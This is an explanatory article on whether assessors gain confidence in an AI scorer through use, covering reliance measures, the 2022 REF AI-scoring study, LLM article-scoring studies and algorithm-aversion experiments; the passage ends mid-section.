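# Whether assessors gain confidence in an AI scorer by using it during review

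## Trust, reliance and accuracy when a machine scores and a person decides

An AI scorer is software that predicts the score or grade a human assessor would give to an item, such as a journal article, a grant application, an essay or a job candidate. The assessor, who may be a peer reviewer, a panel member or a recruiter, judges the item against set criteria. Some institutions already show these predictions to their assessors and others plan to, usually leaving the final decision to the assessor. The Research Excellence Framework (REF) periodically assesses university research in the UK to guide the distribution of public funding. In a 2022 study of AI scoring for the REF, assessors raised the question of whether they would come to trust the scorer by working with it. Whether the scorer would deserve that trust is a separate question that needs different evidence.

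### When the assessor sees the prediction

An assessor can see the machine's score before she reads the item, while she reads it (concurrent advice), or after she has settled on a score of her own, which she may then revise (sequential advice). *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) describes the trade-off between concurrent and sequential advice. Sequential advice lets a researcher see exactly what the machine's score changed, but many workplaces never ask for an independent first judgement, and a person who has committed to a score may cling to it. Concurrent advice may pull the assessor's judgement towards the machine's score, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

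If an assessor sees a predicted 3 before awarding a 3, nobody can tell whether she followed the scorer or would have given a 3 anyway. This is probably why experimenters prefer the sequential order, in which people give a first answer before seeing the machine's. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of how people use AI advice, and 20 of them used this order.

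### Trust and how to measure it

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve her goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Most later work uses this definition. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about the machine shape this attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Reliance is that behaviour, which here means how closely a person's final score follows the AI scorer's.

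Circumstances often keep assessors' reliance on a scorer from matching their trust in it. An assessor may think well of the scorer but ignore it because consulting it takes more time than it saves. Another may think poorly of it but copy its scores because she has forty applications to finish by Friday. Schoeffer and colleagues conclude that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance.

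Researchers usually measure trust by asking people about it. Some use long questionnaires about reliability, predictability and the developers' intentions. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, asked for a single number from 0 to 10 after every decision. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed 7,200 decisions by 240 people who learned each time whether the AI had been right and then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely it was to be right in future. The rating did not change in 67.3% of cases. People may have learned nothing, but they may equally have rounded their answers, got tired, or changed their opinion by less than they bothered to report. An unchanged trust score is therefore weak evidence that experience had no effect.

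In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's stated willingness to rely on an AI system correlated with how often they followed its advice at r = .425, which accounts for about 18% of the variation. Srinivasan and Thomason report much higher correlations, between 0.80 and 0.95, but they grouped decisions by trust level and correlated the group averages, which removes most of the differences between individual decisions. They also pooled decisions from different people, so part of the correlation may arise because more trusting people rely on the AI more, rather than because each person relies on it more as their trust grows.

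In one study, twenty doctors diagnosed simulated patients, first alone and then with a simulated assistant's suggestion. They accepted 26% of the assistant's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

### Measures of reliance

*Knowing About Knowing*, an experimental paper from 2023, sets out several formulas that other researchers also use. The agreement fraction is the share of all final decisions that match the machine's. The switch fraction is the share of cases in which the person changed to the machine's answer, out of those where they first disagreed with it.

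Scores on a scale call for something finer, since an assessor can move part of the way. The conventional measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final score − first score) / (scorer's score − first score)

If a reviewer first gives a grant application 4 out of 10, sees a predicted 8 and settles on 5, she has moved one of the four points towards the prediction, so the weight is 0.25. A weight of 0 means she ignored the prediction, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it. The weight is undefined when her first score equals the prediction.

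Researchers count two kinds of error to judge whether following the scorer was a good idea, which none of these figures shows. Over-reliance is following the scorer when it is wrong. Experiments with recruiters and radiologists have documented one cause, automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Under-reliance is rejecting the scorer when it is right and one's own judgement is wrong. It can stem from algorithm aversion, a preference for human judgement even when an algorithm performs better.

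Counting either error requires knowing the correct answer. In most laboratory tasks the experimenter knows it, as when they invent a patient with a particular diagnosis. An article under peer review has no true grade on file, and the nearest substitute is usually the grade that other experts gave it, which may be wrong. An institution can always find out how often its assessors switched, but it may have no good way to find out how often they should have.

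### One hundred articles

Suppose an assessor must decide whether each of 100 articles deserves the top grade, and each decision has a right answer. She gets 80 right on her own, and the scorer gets 70 right.

| | Scorer right | Scorer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Assessor right | 56 | 24 |
| Assessor wrong | 14 | 6 |

The assessor and the scorer agree on 62 articles, including the 6 they both get wrong, since only two answers are possible. Following the scorer can change the result only on the other 38. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines reliance as the probability that the person goes with the AI when the two differ.

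If the assessor never switches to the scorer's answer, she gets 80 articles right, and if she always switches, she gets 70. Suppose she has come to trust the scorer a fair amount and switches in half of the disagreements, but can't tell when it is right. She gains 7 of the 14 articles that only the scorer had right and loses 12 of the 24 that only she had right. She ends with 75, five fewer than without the scorer. If she instead switches in 10 of the 14 and only 4 of the 24, she ends with 86, more than she or the scorer would get right alone.

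| | Switches in half | Switches selectively |
|---|---|---|
| Switch fraction | 19 of 38 (50%) | 14 of 38 (37%) |
| Final agreement with the scorer | 81 of 100 | 76 of 100 |
| Over-reliance | 12 of 24 (50%) | 4 of 24 (17%) |
| Under-reliance | 7 of 14 (50%) | 4 of 14 (29%) |
| Final accuracy | 75 of 100 | 86 of 100 |

Agreement with the scorer is higher in the column where accuracy is lower, so an institution that took rising agreement as a sign of success would have chosen the less accurate option.

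When the assessor and the scorer disagree, the scorer is right in 14 cases out of 38. Each blind switch to the scorer's answer therefore lowers the number she gets right by about a quarter of an article on average. Had the figures been reversed, with the scorer the better judge, the same blind switching would have raised her score from 70 to 75. So unless she can tell when the scorer is right, more trust can lower or raise her accuracy, depending on which of them is better at the task.

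Guo and colleagues separate how much people rely on a machine from how well they choose when to rely on it. An assessor with perfect insight would switch to the scorer's answer on exactly the 14 articles where only the scorer is right, and would end with 94 right. The selective assessor also switches 14 times, which is the ideal number, but she falls 8 short of 94 because 4 of her switches were mistakes and she missed 4 that she should have made. The assessor who switches in half of the disagreements does so 19 times. Even with perfect insight, 5 of those switches would be wrong, so she could get at most 89 articles right. She actually falls 19 short of 94. Switching too often accounts for 5 of the 19 (a reliance loss, in the terms of Guo and colleagues), and switching on the wrong articles accounts for the other 14 (a discrimination loss). The ceiling of 94 is generous, since it assumes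 that a good enough reader could settle every disagreement.

Guo and colleagues found the same split in real data when they reanalysed a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission questions with AI help. The participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this excess lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from accepting the AI's answers on questions where they should not have.

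Schoeffer and colleagues show how widely accuracy can vary when a person receives yes-or-no recommendations that are right 70% of the time and follows 70% of them. If she overrides only wrong recommendations, her accuracy is 100%. If she overrides only correct ones, it is 40%. If she cannot tell the difference at all, her expected accuracy is 58%. We can therefore tell almost nothing about her accuracy from how often she followed the machine.

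The term over-reliance can mislead readers of this literature. Under what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, any final answer that matches a wrong recommendation counts as over-reliance, whatever the person thought beforehand. An assessor who never looked at the scorer would therefore show over-reliance on 6 of the 30 articles it got wrong, because she made the same mistakes unaided. The table above avoids this problem by counting only articles where her first answer differed from the scorer's, but this requires a record of that answer.

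### Three kinds of transparency

Calibrated trust matches how accurate the scorer is, both overall and on the item at hand. Lee and See treat these as separate achievements. A person's general level of trust may fit the machine's general capability but fail to follow changes in that capability from one situation to the next. The assessor in the example could know that the scorer is right 70% of the time. If she knew only that and roughly how accurate she is herself, she should keep her own answer in every dispute, and she would stay at 80. To reach 86, she needs some way to spot the articles on which the scorer is more likely to be right than wrong.

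People who call for more transparency in AI scoring can mean information about how the scorer works, how accurate it has been, or how certain the score is for a particular item. Lee and See distinguished information about a machine's process from information about its performance. A certainty figure for each item is a third kind of information, and it addresses the 38 disagreements most directly.

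*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) surveyed experiments on explaining how an AI reaches its answers and found that explanations had rarely produced appropriate reliance, meaning that people follow correct advice and reject incorrect advice. A newer experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), found small gains of 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points from adding explanations in plain language. But people overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance, so the gains are not evidence that explanations helped people recognise bad advice.

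Some older evidence favours disclosing an AI's past accuracy. In a 2019 experiment by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. Some saw the AI's answer with the influential words highlighted, and others saw it with a statement of the AI's accuracy. According to a reanalysis by Guo and colleagues, the two groups lost about the same amount by relying on the AI too much or too little, but those shown the accuracy figure were better at following it in the right cases. However, the AI outperformed the participants so consistently that the experiment was a poor test of whether a person and a machine can do better together than apart.

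A scorer's stated confidence in an item is useful only if it is accurate, meaning that about 80% of the items scored with 80% confidence should be right. Even accurate confidence figures may not stop people from accepting wrong answers. The doctors studied by Srinivasan and Thomason saw such a figure beside every suggested diagnosis, and still accepted a quarter of the wrong suggestions when their trust was high. Raees and Papangelis list showing the AI's uncertainty among the measures with no effect on appropriate reliance, though they cite only one study for it.

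### What to ask of each case

Laboratory results of this kind may not hold for professional assessors. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 recruited novices, and most measured reliance decision by decision without following how it developed over time. Assessors who say that they would gain confidence through use are predicting a change over time. Evidence from institutions is more relevant but tends to be partial, such as a survey of opinions at one institution or a log of changed scores at another.

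We can compare cases where a machine scores and a person decides by asking three questions. Did the assessors' confidence in the scorer change as they used it? Did their reliance on it change, so that their final scores followed its predictions more or less closely than before? Were their final scores better than the ones they would have given alone?

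## The 2022 UK study of AI scoring for the Research Excellence Framework

More than a thousand experts spend about a year scoring the research that UK universities submit to the REF. They sit on 34 sub-panels, one for each subject area (unit of assessment), and award each journal article between one and four stars for its originality, significance and rigour. After the 2021 exercise, the UK's four higher education funding bodies asked a team at the University of Wolverhampton to study whether software could do some of this work. In *Can REF output quality scores be assigned by AI?*, Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues (2022) built and tested a scorer, proposed four ways of using it and asked panel members what they thought.

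### What the scorer worked from

The team received the panels' provisional scores for 148,977 journal articles, nearly all of those in the 2021 exercise. They used machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in articles that experts have already scored and uses those patterns to predict the scores of other articles. Articles scored one or two stars earn a university no funding, so the team merged those two scores and had the program predict one of three levels.

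For each article the program had about 1,000 properties. Nine were basic facts about the article and its authors:

- how often other work had cited it, compared with articles from the same field and year
- the number of authors, of institutions and of countries
- how many articles the first author had published, and how often others cited them
- the citation record of the most cited author on the team
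- the length in pages and the readability of the abstract

The tenth was the journal's average citation rate. The rest were mostly words and short phrases from the title, abstract and keywords, along with journal names.

None of these properties directly measures originality or rigour. The words seem to have helped mainly by revealing the house style of prestigious journals. For instance, "we" appeared in over 72% of four-star articles but in under 44% of one- or two-star articles. Some phrases, such as "randomly assigned" in medicine, pointed to a respected method. The team also tried adding counts of words, figures and tables from the full text, but the predictions became slightly worse. They could get usable text for fewer than half of the articles.

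### How accurate it was

The main tests covered 84,966 articles from 2014 to 2018, according to *Predicting article quality scores with machine learning* (Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues, 2022), a condensed version of the study. Within each unit of assessment, the program learned from half the articles and predicted the scores of the other half. The team repeated this with ten random splits and counted how often the prediction matched the panel's score.

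The program's scores matched the assessors' between 65% and 72% of the time in the eight best units (Clinical Medicine, Public Health, Agriculture, Earth Systems, Chemistry, Physics, Mathematical Sciences and Economics). Giving every article the most common score in its unit would have matched between 42% and 59% of the time, depending on the unit and the year. In the arts and humanities, the program did little better than that.

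The program also estimated how likely each prediction was to be right. Keeping only the predictions with the highest estimates left 2,879 articles on which the scorer matched the panels 85% of the time. Requiring 95% agreement left 582. The selected articles were probably easy cases, such as a much-cited clinical trial by a large international team in a leading journal, or an uncited article by a new author in an obscure one. The estimates were fairly accurate and, if anything, too low in units with many articles, but they tended to be too high in small units. A panel member in Clinical Medicine would therefore have had much better reason to use them than one in Philosophy.

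For comparison, Thelwall and colleagues estimated that two sets of human assessors in the same unit would agree on about 86% of articles. They based this on articles that more than one co-author had submitted to the REF. When the same unit scored an article twice, the two scores matched 98.9% of the time, but many panels had probably compared or copied the scores. The team therefore used Archaeology, a unit that did not seem to have done this, where the rate was 86.4% across only 44 articles. They call this a weak estimate. When different units scored the same article, they agreed only 58.9% of the time, although units may legitimately apply different criteria.

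The scorer's 72% is therefore probably lower than a second human assessor would achieve, but the benchmark is too unreliable to estimate the gap. The 85% figure also doesn't show that the scorer equals a human on easy articles, because the 86% covers both easy and hard articles, and human assessors presumably agree more often on the easy ones.

The panels' own scores are not a perfect standard either. One focus group participant pointed out that a panel member with several borderline articles from one university might round some up and others down. The university's overall result would be fair, but the individual scores would be partly arbitrary, so no program could predict them.

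To find out where the scorer went wrong, the team examined 500 articles from the five most predictable units. The scorer had given all of them the wrong score despite a high estimated probability of being right. The team suspected that panels had marked down large clinical trials with negative results, as well as widely cited guidelines that committees had drawn up without much new research. Conversely, panels may have valued rarely cited work on medical ethics. The team lacked expertise in these subjects and was seldom confident about why a score was wrong.

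An assessor who used the scorer might learn to recognise the kinds of articles it scores wrongly and overrule it on them, but she would need to see its predictions beside her own scores often enough to notice the errors.

### Four ways to use the scorer

Under Strategy 1, panels score all articles from the latest two years, which have had little time to gather citations, and a random half of the older articles. The AI program learns from these scores and then scores the remaining articles in the eight units where it is most accurate. Assessors would not review those articles, so they would have no chance to compare the program's predictions with their own judgement.

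Strategy 2 starts the same way, but the scorer's predictions are used only for articles it can predict with 85% accuracy. The panels score the rest in a second round. They would need some procedure for judging the probabilities attached to the predictions, so they would learn a little about how certain the scorer is. They would still not score the articles left to the scorer, so they could not check those predictions against their own reading.

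Strategy 3 uses active learning, in which the program selects the examples it will learn from:

1. The panel scores a random 10% of the articles.
2. The program learns from these scores, predicts the rest and selects the 10% for which its predictions are least likely to be right.
3. The panel scores the selected articles, and the program learns again from the larger set.
4. The cycle repeats until the predictions for the remaining articles are at least 85% accurate, or until the panel has scored everything.

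The team simulated this process with the existing scores in twelve units. Chemistry reached the threshold after its panel had scored 70% of the articles, Clinical Medicine after 80% and five other units after 90%. The remaining five never reached it, so their panels would have had to score every article.

Active learning involves the most back-and-forth between panel and program, with up to nine rounds in which the scores from one batch determine the next. But it would give assessors a poor view of the scorer's accuracy, because they would work on the articles it predicts worst and would not read those it predicts best. If they saw its predictions for their own batches, they would probably underrate it, but the plan includes no step for showing them those predictions. They would see which articles the program selected and perhaps an accuracy figure that rose from round to round, which might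 reassure them without helping them judge any particular score.

Under Strategy 4, people do all the scoring. Once a panel has reliably scored at least half of its articles, its members receive the predictions with their probabilities and decide how to use them. They might use them to check their own scores for anomalies, replace a third reviewer, or settle difficult cases near the end. For an article that crosses disciplines, they could also look at predictions from other units' models.

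Of the four strategies, only this one would routinely show assessors a predicted score for an article they were judging themselves. If an assessor had already recorded a score, the prediction would be sequential advice.

| | Rounds of panel scoring | Articles left to the scorer | Share of all REF articles | Accuracy on those articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1: fixed share | 1 | 12,639 | 9.3% | 65–72% |
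| Strategy 2: likely predictions only | 2 | 2,879 | 2.1% | 85% |
| Strategy 3: active learning | up to 9 | 3,688 | 2.7% | at least 85% |
| Strategy 4: advice to panels | 1 | none | none | not applicable |

The team estimated that active learning at 85% accuracy would save the REF only as much time as about 25 of its 1,000 panel members spend on journal articles.

### The focus groups and the remark about interaction

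The team held online focus groups, mostly in May and June 2022, to discuss the first results with panel members. The participants had received brief summaries of the findings but had not used the scorer. The report lists their suggestions anonymously.

One suggestion was that Strategy 3, and perhaps Strategies 2 and 4, had an advantage because "the assessors may be more confident in the AI if they interact with it". This suggestion probably came from a single participant, since the list marks a few points that two people made independently and this one is unmarked.

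The study did not test whether assessors gain confidence in the scorer by using it. All its experiments ran the scorer on articles that panels had already scored, and no assessor saw a prediction while making a decision. The suggestion that they would gain confidence is therefore a guess about a system that none of them had used. It is also unclear whether greater confidence would mean speaking better of the scorer or following it more often.

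In some units, assessors who came to trust the scorer by using it would have been wrong to do so. The correlation between predicted and actual scores for individual articles was 0.56 in Clinical Medicine but only 0.07 in Philosophy and 0.03 in Art and Design (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship). Using the scorer might also have lowered assessors' confidence. Thelwall and colleagues warn that the REF could lose credibility if people found clearly wrong predictions, even if most predictions were right.

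Most participants preferred some version of Strategy 4. Two recommended Strategy 3, and one wanted no AI. Supporters of Strategy 4 liked that it resembled existing practice, since panels in eleven units could already consult citation data, for instance to break a tie between two assessors. If the scorer failed, the panels could carry on without it. Others thought even this strategy would add more administration than it was worth.

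The objections to active learning were mostly practical, and the few panel chairs who took part were among its strongest opponents. Chairs assign articles according to their members' expertise, which already takes a lot of time. The program might select a batch with too many articles for one specialist and hardly any for another. Members also give up much of their summer to the work and want their whole allocation at the start so they can plan around it. With up to nine rounds, everyone would have to wait for the slowest member before starting the next batch.

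Another objection was that panels need time to settle on a common scoring standard. In at least two units, members rarely used the extreme scores early on. A program trained on scores from the first batches would learn a standard that the panel later abandoned. Its predictions might then look wrong to the assessors when they were supposed to be gaining confidence in it.

Participants also doubted that the scorer would save much effort, because the articles it could predict reliably were probably quick for an expert to score anyway. Several considered 85% accuracy too low. In one unit whose members had agreed unusually often, participants mentioned 90% or even 95%. Universities were also unlikely to accept changes in their rankings because of AI.

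### When assessors may see the predictions

Focus group participants also warned that under Strategy 4 the REF would need rules on when assessors could view the predictions, to keep the predictions from influencing their judgment too much. This risk, known as anchoring, comes from the same contact with the scorer that one participant hoped would build assessors' confidence.

Thelwall and colleagues responded with a rule. If the REF adopted Strategy 4, it should hide all predictions from a panel until three conditions held:

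- The panel has evaluated at least half of its articles.
- Its members have compared their scores enough for these to be close to their eventual level of accuracy.
- The panel is nearing the end of the assessment period and dealing with the remaining difficult cases.

The first condition is partly a technical requirement, because the program learns from those scores. Together, the conditions would protect most of the panel's judgements from anchoring, since members would make them before any predictions appeared. But a member who had not yet scored one of the last articles could still see the prediction first, unless the panel required her to record her own score beforehand.

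The rule would also leave assessors little time to get to know the scorer. They would start using it in the final weeks, mostly on articles that people had found hard to score. The study did not measure the scorer's accuracy on such articles, and it may be less accurate on them, because the articles it predicts best seem to be the ones experts find easy. A panel might therefore form its opinion of the scorer from unrepresentative cases.

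An alternative within Strategy 4 would have given some panels initial predictions from models trained on the 2021 scores. Assessors would then have had much longer with the scorer, but the predictions might have anchored their judgements from the start. The predictions would also have been less accurate, because fields and scoring standards change. The number of four-star journal articles had risen by 60% between the 2014 and 2021 exercises. The team recommended training new models on scores from the next exercise.

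Once the predictions became visible, assessors would see a probability for each article and the scorer's overall accuracy in their unit. The team also proposed asking panel members, after they had seen the predictions and finished the next REF, how they felt about letting such predictions replace citation data. But a survey at the end cannot show whether experience with the scorer changed anyone's opinion unless the same people also answer it at the beginning.

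Thelwall and colleagues advised against using any of the strategies to make decisions. They considered Strategy 4 the best, but thought its small benefits did not justify the extra administration or the possible harm from rewarding journal prestige and other properties that universities could manipulate. For the next REF, they recommended only pilot testing, to find out whether predictions and their probabilities would help any unit, alongside citation data or in place of it.

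### Scoring articles with language models

The 2022 team thought a much better scorer would have to be something like a scholar in its field, able to take in full texts and much of the literature, and they called this a distant goal. OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month, and researchers soon began asking large language models (LLMs), which are trained on vast amounts of text, to score articles directly. An LLM can work from the written instructions that the REF gives its human assessors, without citation counts or a sample of local scores to learn from.

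Thelwall (2025), in *In which fields do ChatGPT 4o scores align better than citations*, used ChatGPT to score 107,212 articles from the 2021 exercise. He gave each article's title and abstract to two versions, 4o and the cheaper 4o-mini, and averaged the scores from five attempts because the model often scores the same article differently. The REF had already destroyed the scores of individual articles, so he compared the model's scores with the average score for journal articles from the same department.

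The rank correlation across all articles was 0.42 for ChatGPT 4o, 0.44 for the two versions combined, and 0.22 for citation rates. ChatGPT 4o did better than early citation data in 26 of the 34 units, including many where citations are a weak indicator of quality.

We cannot tell from these figures whether LLMs are more accurate than the 2022 scorer, because the earlier percentages count exact matches with an article's own score, while the newer correlations compare rankings with a departmental average. Even a perfect scorer would fall well short of a correlation of 1 on this test, because good departments also produce weaker articles. On the other hand, the correlations may be inflated because the model partly recognises the kinds of topic that strong departments work on, or because it picked up the published departmental results during training. Thelwall thinks the second possibility is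 unlikely but cannot rule it out. OpenAI paid for part of the study.

*Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues, 2026) used confidential ratings to avoid the problem of public results. The 58 articles came from the University of Sheffield's Information School, where colleagues had rated them in preparation for the REF. The researchers had ChatGPT 4o, ChatGPT 4o-mini and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash score each article 30 times. The average scores correlated moderately with the human ratings, but the sample was too small to establish which model was best. The researchers ran the models in March 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the newer models that have replaced them.

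An assessor would learn very little from a single LLM score. When Gemini received the articles as PDFs, it gave three stars in 1,657 of 1,740 attempts. The small differences that remain after averaging are useful mainly for ranking articles. Seeing that an article ranks in the top tenth of its group would help an assessor more than seeing that it scored 3.05.

The models also write a report for each score, which the 2022 scorer could not do. Langfeldt and colleagues compared a sample of these reports with the human ones and found that the models' reports were longer, more positive and less specific. ChatGPT produced an 800-word review of one 180-word abstract. Another review, also based on an abstract alone, included a request for details about the participants and the coding of the data that were already in the full article. Giving the models the full text did not clearly improve their scores,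 which suggests they were guessing from general features of the writing rather than evaluating the research.

Because an LLM's reports sound plausible, assessors could trust its scores more than their accuracy warrants. Thelwall therefore recommends reminding experts who receive LLM scores that the scores are only guesses based on the abstract. Neither he nor Langfeldt and colleagues tested how assessors respond to such scores when scoring the same articles themselves.

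## Experiments in which people watched an algorithm predict student performance

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports laboratory experiments in which people watched a statistical model predict how well students would do. They became less confident in the model and less willing to use it, even though it predicted better than they did. Seven years later, and without evidence, the focus group participant expected the opposite in a similar case, that assessors would gain confidence in the REF scorer by interacting with it.

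Researchers had known since the 1950s that simple formulas often predict better than experts. A 2000 review cited by Dietvorst and colleagues combined 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour and found that formulas did about 10% better on average. Experts often preferred their own judgement anyway, and most explanations for this were anecdotal. Dietvorst and colleagues suspected that people forgive a person's mistakes more readily than a machine's.

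### Predicting the success of MBA students

In the first of five studies, 361 people played admissions officers for a Master of Business Administration (MBA) programme. They saw eight facts about each of several real former students, such as test scores, work experience and interview quality, and used them to predict the student's percentile in the class on a measure of success. This measure combined grades, the respect of fellow students, the prestige of the first employer and career progress two years after graduation. The researchers had built a statistical model that used the same eight facts. They told participants that the model was sophisticated but not how accurate it was.

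The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three of the groups went through 15 practice cases and learned the student's true percentile after each one:

- The model group saw the model's predictions.
- The human group made their own predictions.
- The model-and-human group made their own predictions and also saw the model's.
- The control group skipped the practice.

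Everyone then moved on to ten more students and could earn $1 for each prediction within 5 percentiles of the correct answer. Before starting, participants chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their pay. The choice applied to all ten students, so participants could not use the model's predictions for only some of them.

The model predicted student performance more accurately than the participants did. Its predictions correlated with the true results at 0.53, compared with 0.16 for the participants' predictions, and its average error was 22 percentiles, compared with 27 for theirs. But people who had watched the model make predictions were less likely to choose it than people who had not. This was true even of those who had seen it outperform them, who made up about two-thirds of the people who saw both sets of predictions.

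Two of the other studies used an easier task, ranking US states by their number of departing air passengers. The model's errors were about half as large as the participants', but watching it still made people less likely to choose it. The larger study, with 1,036 participants, was a direct replication of the smaller one. In another study, people chose between the model's predictions and a stranger's, and those who had watched the model again chose it less often. Attachment to one's own judgement therefore can't fully explain this, although people did seem more willing to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves.

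### Why a better forecaster lost support

After the first study, participants rated their confidence in the model and in themselves from 1 to 5. They also estimated how often the model's predictions and their own would be within 5 percentiles of the truth. The last column below shows the actual rates, calculated from the average bonuses.

| | Saw neither | Saw own predictions | Saw model's predictions | Saw both | Actual |
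|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the model | 3.04 | 3.17 | 2.49 | 2.63 | |
| Confidence in themselves | 2.70 | 2.47 | 2.60 | 2.66 | |
| Model expected within 5 percentiles | 47% | 48% | 28% | 37% | 18% |
| Themselves expected within 5 percentiles | 37% | 27% | 33% | 32% | 14% |

People lost confidence in the model after watching it make predictions, but they did not reliably lose confidence in themselves after making their own, even though their errors were larger. Those who saw both sets of predictions ended up about equally confident in the model and in themselves, and most of them chose the human. People therefore generally had to be clearly more confident in the model before they would choose it.

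In every group Dietvorst and colleagues asked, people thought the model was more likely than a person to make a perfect prediction. This does not support the idea that people avoid a model because they think only a human can be exactly right. A likelier explanation is that they expect humans to improve. Participants rated the model as better at weighing information consistently, but themselves as better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. Someone who believes this has a reason to discount her own past errors and to expect the model's to continue. The belief was wrong, at least over the length of the experiment. In the second study, all 206 participants practised on 15 students with feedback, and their average error fell from 29.1 percentiles to only 28.6.

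The table also shows that people greatly overestimated the model's accuracy at first, and overestimated it by less after watching it. If the goal is calibrated trust, their lower confidence was an improvement. Their choices got worse because they remained at least as overoptimistic about their own accuracy. An institution therefore can't conclude that its assessors have misjudged a scorer just because their confidence in it has fallen. It would also need to know how accurate the assessors think they are, and how accurate they really are.

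### Permission to adjust the predictions

These participants had to accept all of the model's predictions or none, whereas most assessors can override a score. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016) that even a little control makes people much more willing to use a model. They asked 288 people to predict how 20 real high school students had ranked on a standardised mathematics test. This time they told everyone that the model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

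When using the model meant accepting its predictions unchanged, 32% of participants chose to use it. The share was 76% when they could move each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% when they could replace 10 of the 20 predictions with their own.

A second experiment, with 816 people online, tested how little control people needed to choose the model. When they could not change its predictions, 47% chose it. The share was 71% when they could move the predictions by up to either 10 or 5 percentiles, and 68% when the limit was 2. People with the limit of 2 moved the predictions by only 1.3 percentiles on average. Changes that small hardly affect the result, so participants apparently cared about having some say but not much about how large it was.

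The groups that could adjust the predictions were also more accurate, because fewer of their members rejected the model and relied on their own, worse predictions. The adjustments themselves do not seem to have improved accuracy. In a third experiment, 818 people made two sets of ten predictions and learned their average error on the first set before choosing a method for the second.

| Method chosen for the second set | Average error in percentiles |
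|---|---|
| Model's predictions, unchanged | 18.2 |
| Model's predictions, adjusted by up to 10 | 17.9 |
| Model's predictions, adjusted without limit | 20.3 |
| Own predictions only | 24.5 |

The difference between the first two rows could easily be due to chance. People also picked their own method, so the people in each row may differ in other ways. In the first set, however, the researchers assigned the methods at random, and people who could adjust the model's predictions without limit again did worse than people who had to accept them.

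The third experiment also offers some support for the focus group participant's idea. Of the people who had been free to adjust the model in the first set, 30% chose to use it unchanged in the second, compared with 12% of those who had been forced to accept its predictions. Those who had been free to adjust it also had more confidence in the model relative to themselves. Being able to intervene may therefore build confidence that watching does not. But the forced group had made no predictions of their own, so they had no feedback on how badly they would have done and may have overestimated their own ability.

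A right to override should thus make assessors more willing to accept a scorer. Whether their scores also become more accurate depends on whether the scorer is better at the task than they are and whether they have information it lacks. In the experiments, both conditions favoured the model. It predicted better than the participants, so relying on it more was likely to help. Participants also had exactly the same facts as the model, which gave them little basis for correcting it. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that large adjustments can improve a prediction when people have information the model lacks.

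A REF panel member, who reads the whole article, would often have information that the 2022 scorer lacked. The scorer was also probably less accurate than the panel member, so accuracy could fall if panel members accepted its scores as readily as the participants accepted their model's predictions. Limiting adjustments might make this worse by blocking the most important corrections. A limit would also be hard to apply to a scale of one to four stars, where the smallest change is a whole star.

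The first experiment included one more group, who saw each of the model's predictions before entering their own and could use it however they liked. Their answers differed from the model's by 8 percentiles on average, compared with 19 for people who had not seen its predictions. Dietvorst and colleagues attribute this to anchoring and consider it helpful, since it kept people from making very large errors. With a less accurate scorer, anchoring would have made good judgements worse.

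### When people prefer the algorithm

Most participants in the 2015 study who had not seen the model perform chose it over a human, though later writers often cited the study as evidence that people dislike algorithms in general. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found in *Algorithm appreciation* that people often give advice more weight when they think it comes from an algorithm.

In Logg and colleagues' first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds" and could then revise their guess. Some were told that the figure came from an algorithm and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, since the algorithm took an average. The weight of advice was 0.45 with the algorithm label and 0.30 with the human one. It was also higher with the algorithm label when people predicted the chart positions of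 songs (0.37 and 0.21) and how much a stranger would like a potential date (0.38 and 0.26). Logg and colleagues also asked 119 academic researchers to predict the result of the dating experiment. On average, the researchers expected people to favour the human advice.

When participants could choose their adviser, 39 of 52 preferred the algorithm to another person. However, nobody in these experiments saw the algorithm make a mistake before deciding how far to follow it. The preference for the algorithm also weakened when participants chose between its estimate and their own, and among experienced professionals who make forecasts regularly. Both situations resemble an assessor's. The professionals gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, which hurt their accuracy. A 1986 experiment cited by Dietvorst and colleagues likewise found that people who knew a subject well relied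 less on a formula and did worse as a result.

Peer reviewers are experts who already have an opinion of the article, so they may well start out more sceptical of a scorer than the general public would. Scepticism made the professionals less accurate because the advice they discounted was good. A philosopher on a REF panel who ignored the 2022 scorer would have lost very little accuracy, because its predictions in philosophy were almost unrelated to the panel's scores.

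### Forty rounds with feedback and pay

In *Reducing Algorithm Aversion Through Experience*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2021) tested whether algorithm aversion fades when people have longer to learn. In each of 40 rounds, 143 students at a German university chose whether to predict the direction of an invented share's price themselves or leave the prediction to an algorithm. They earned 50 cents each time the prediction they used was right.

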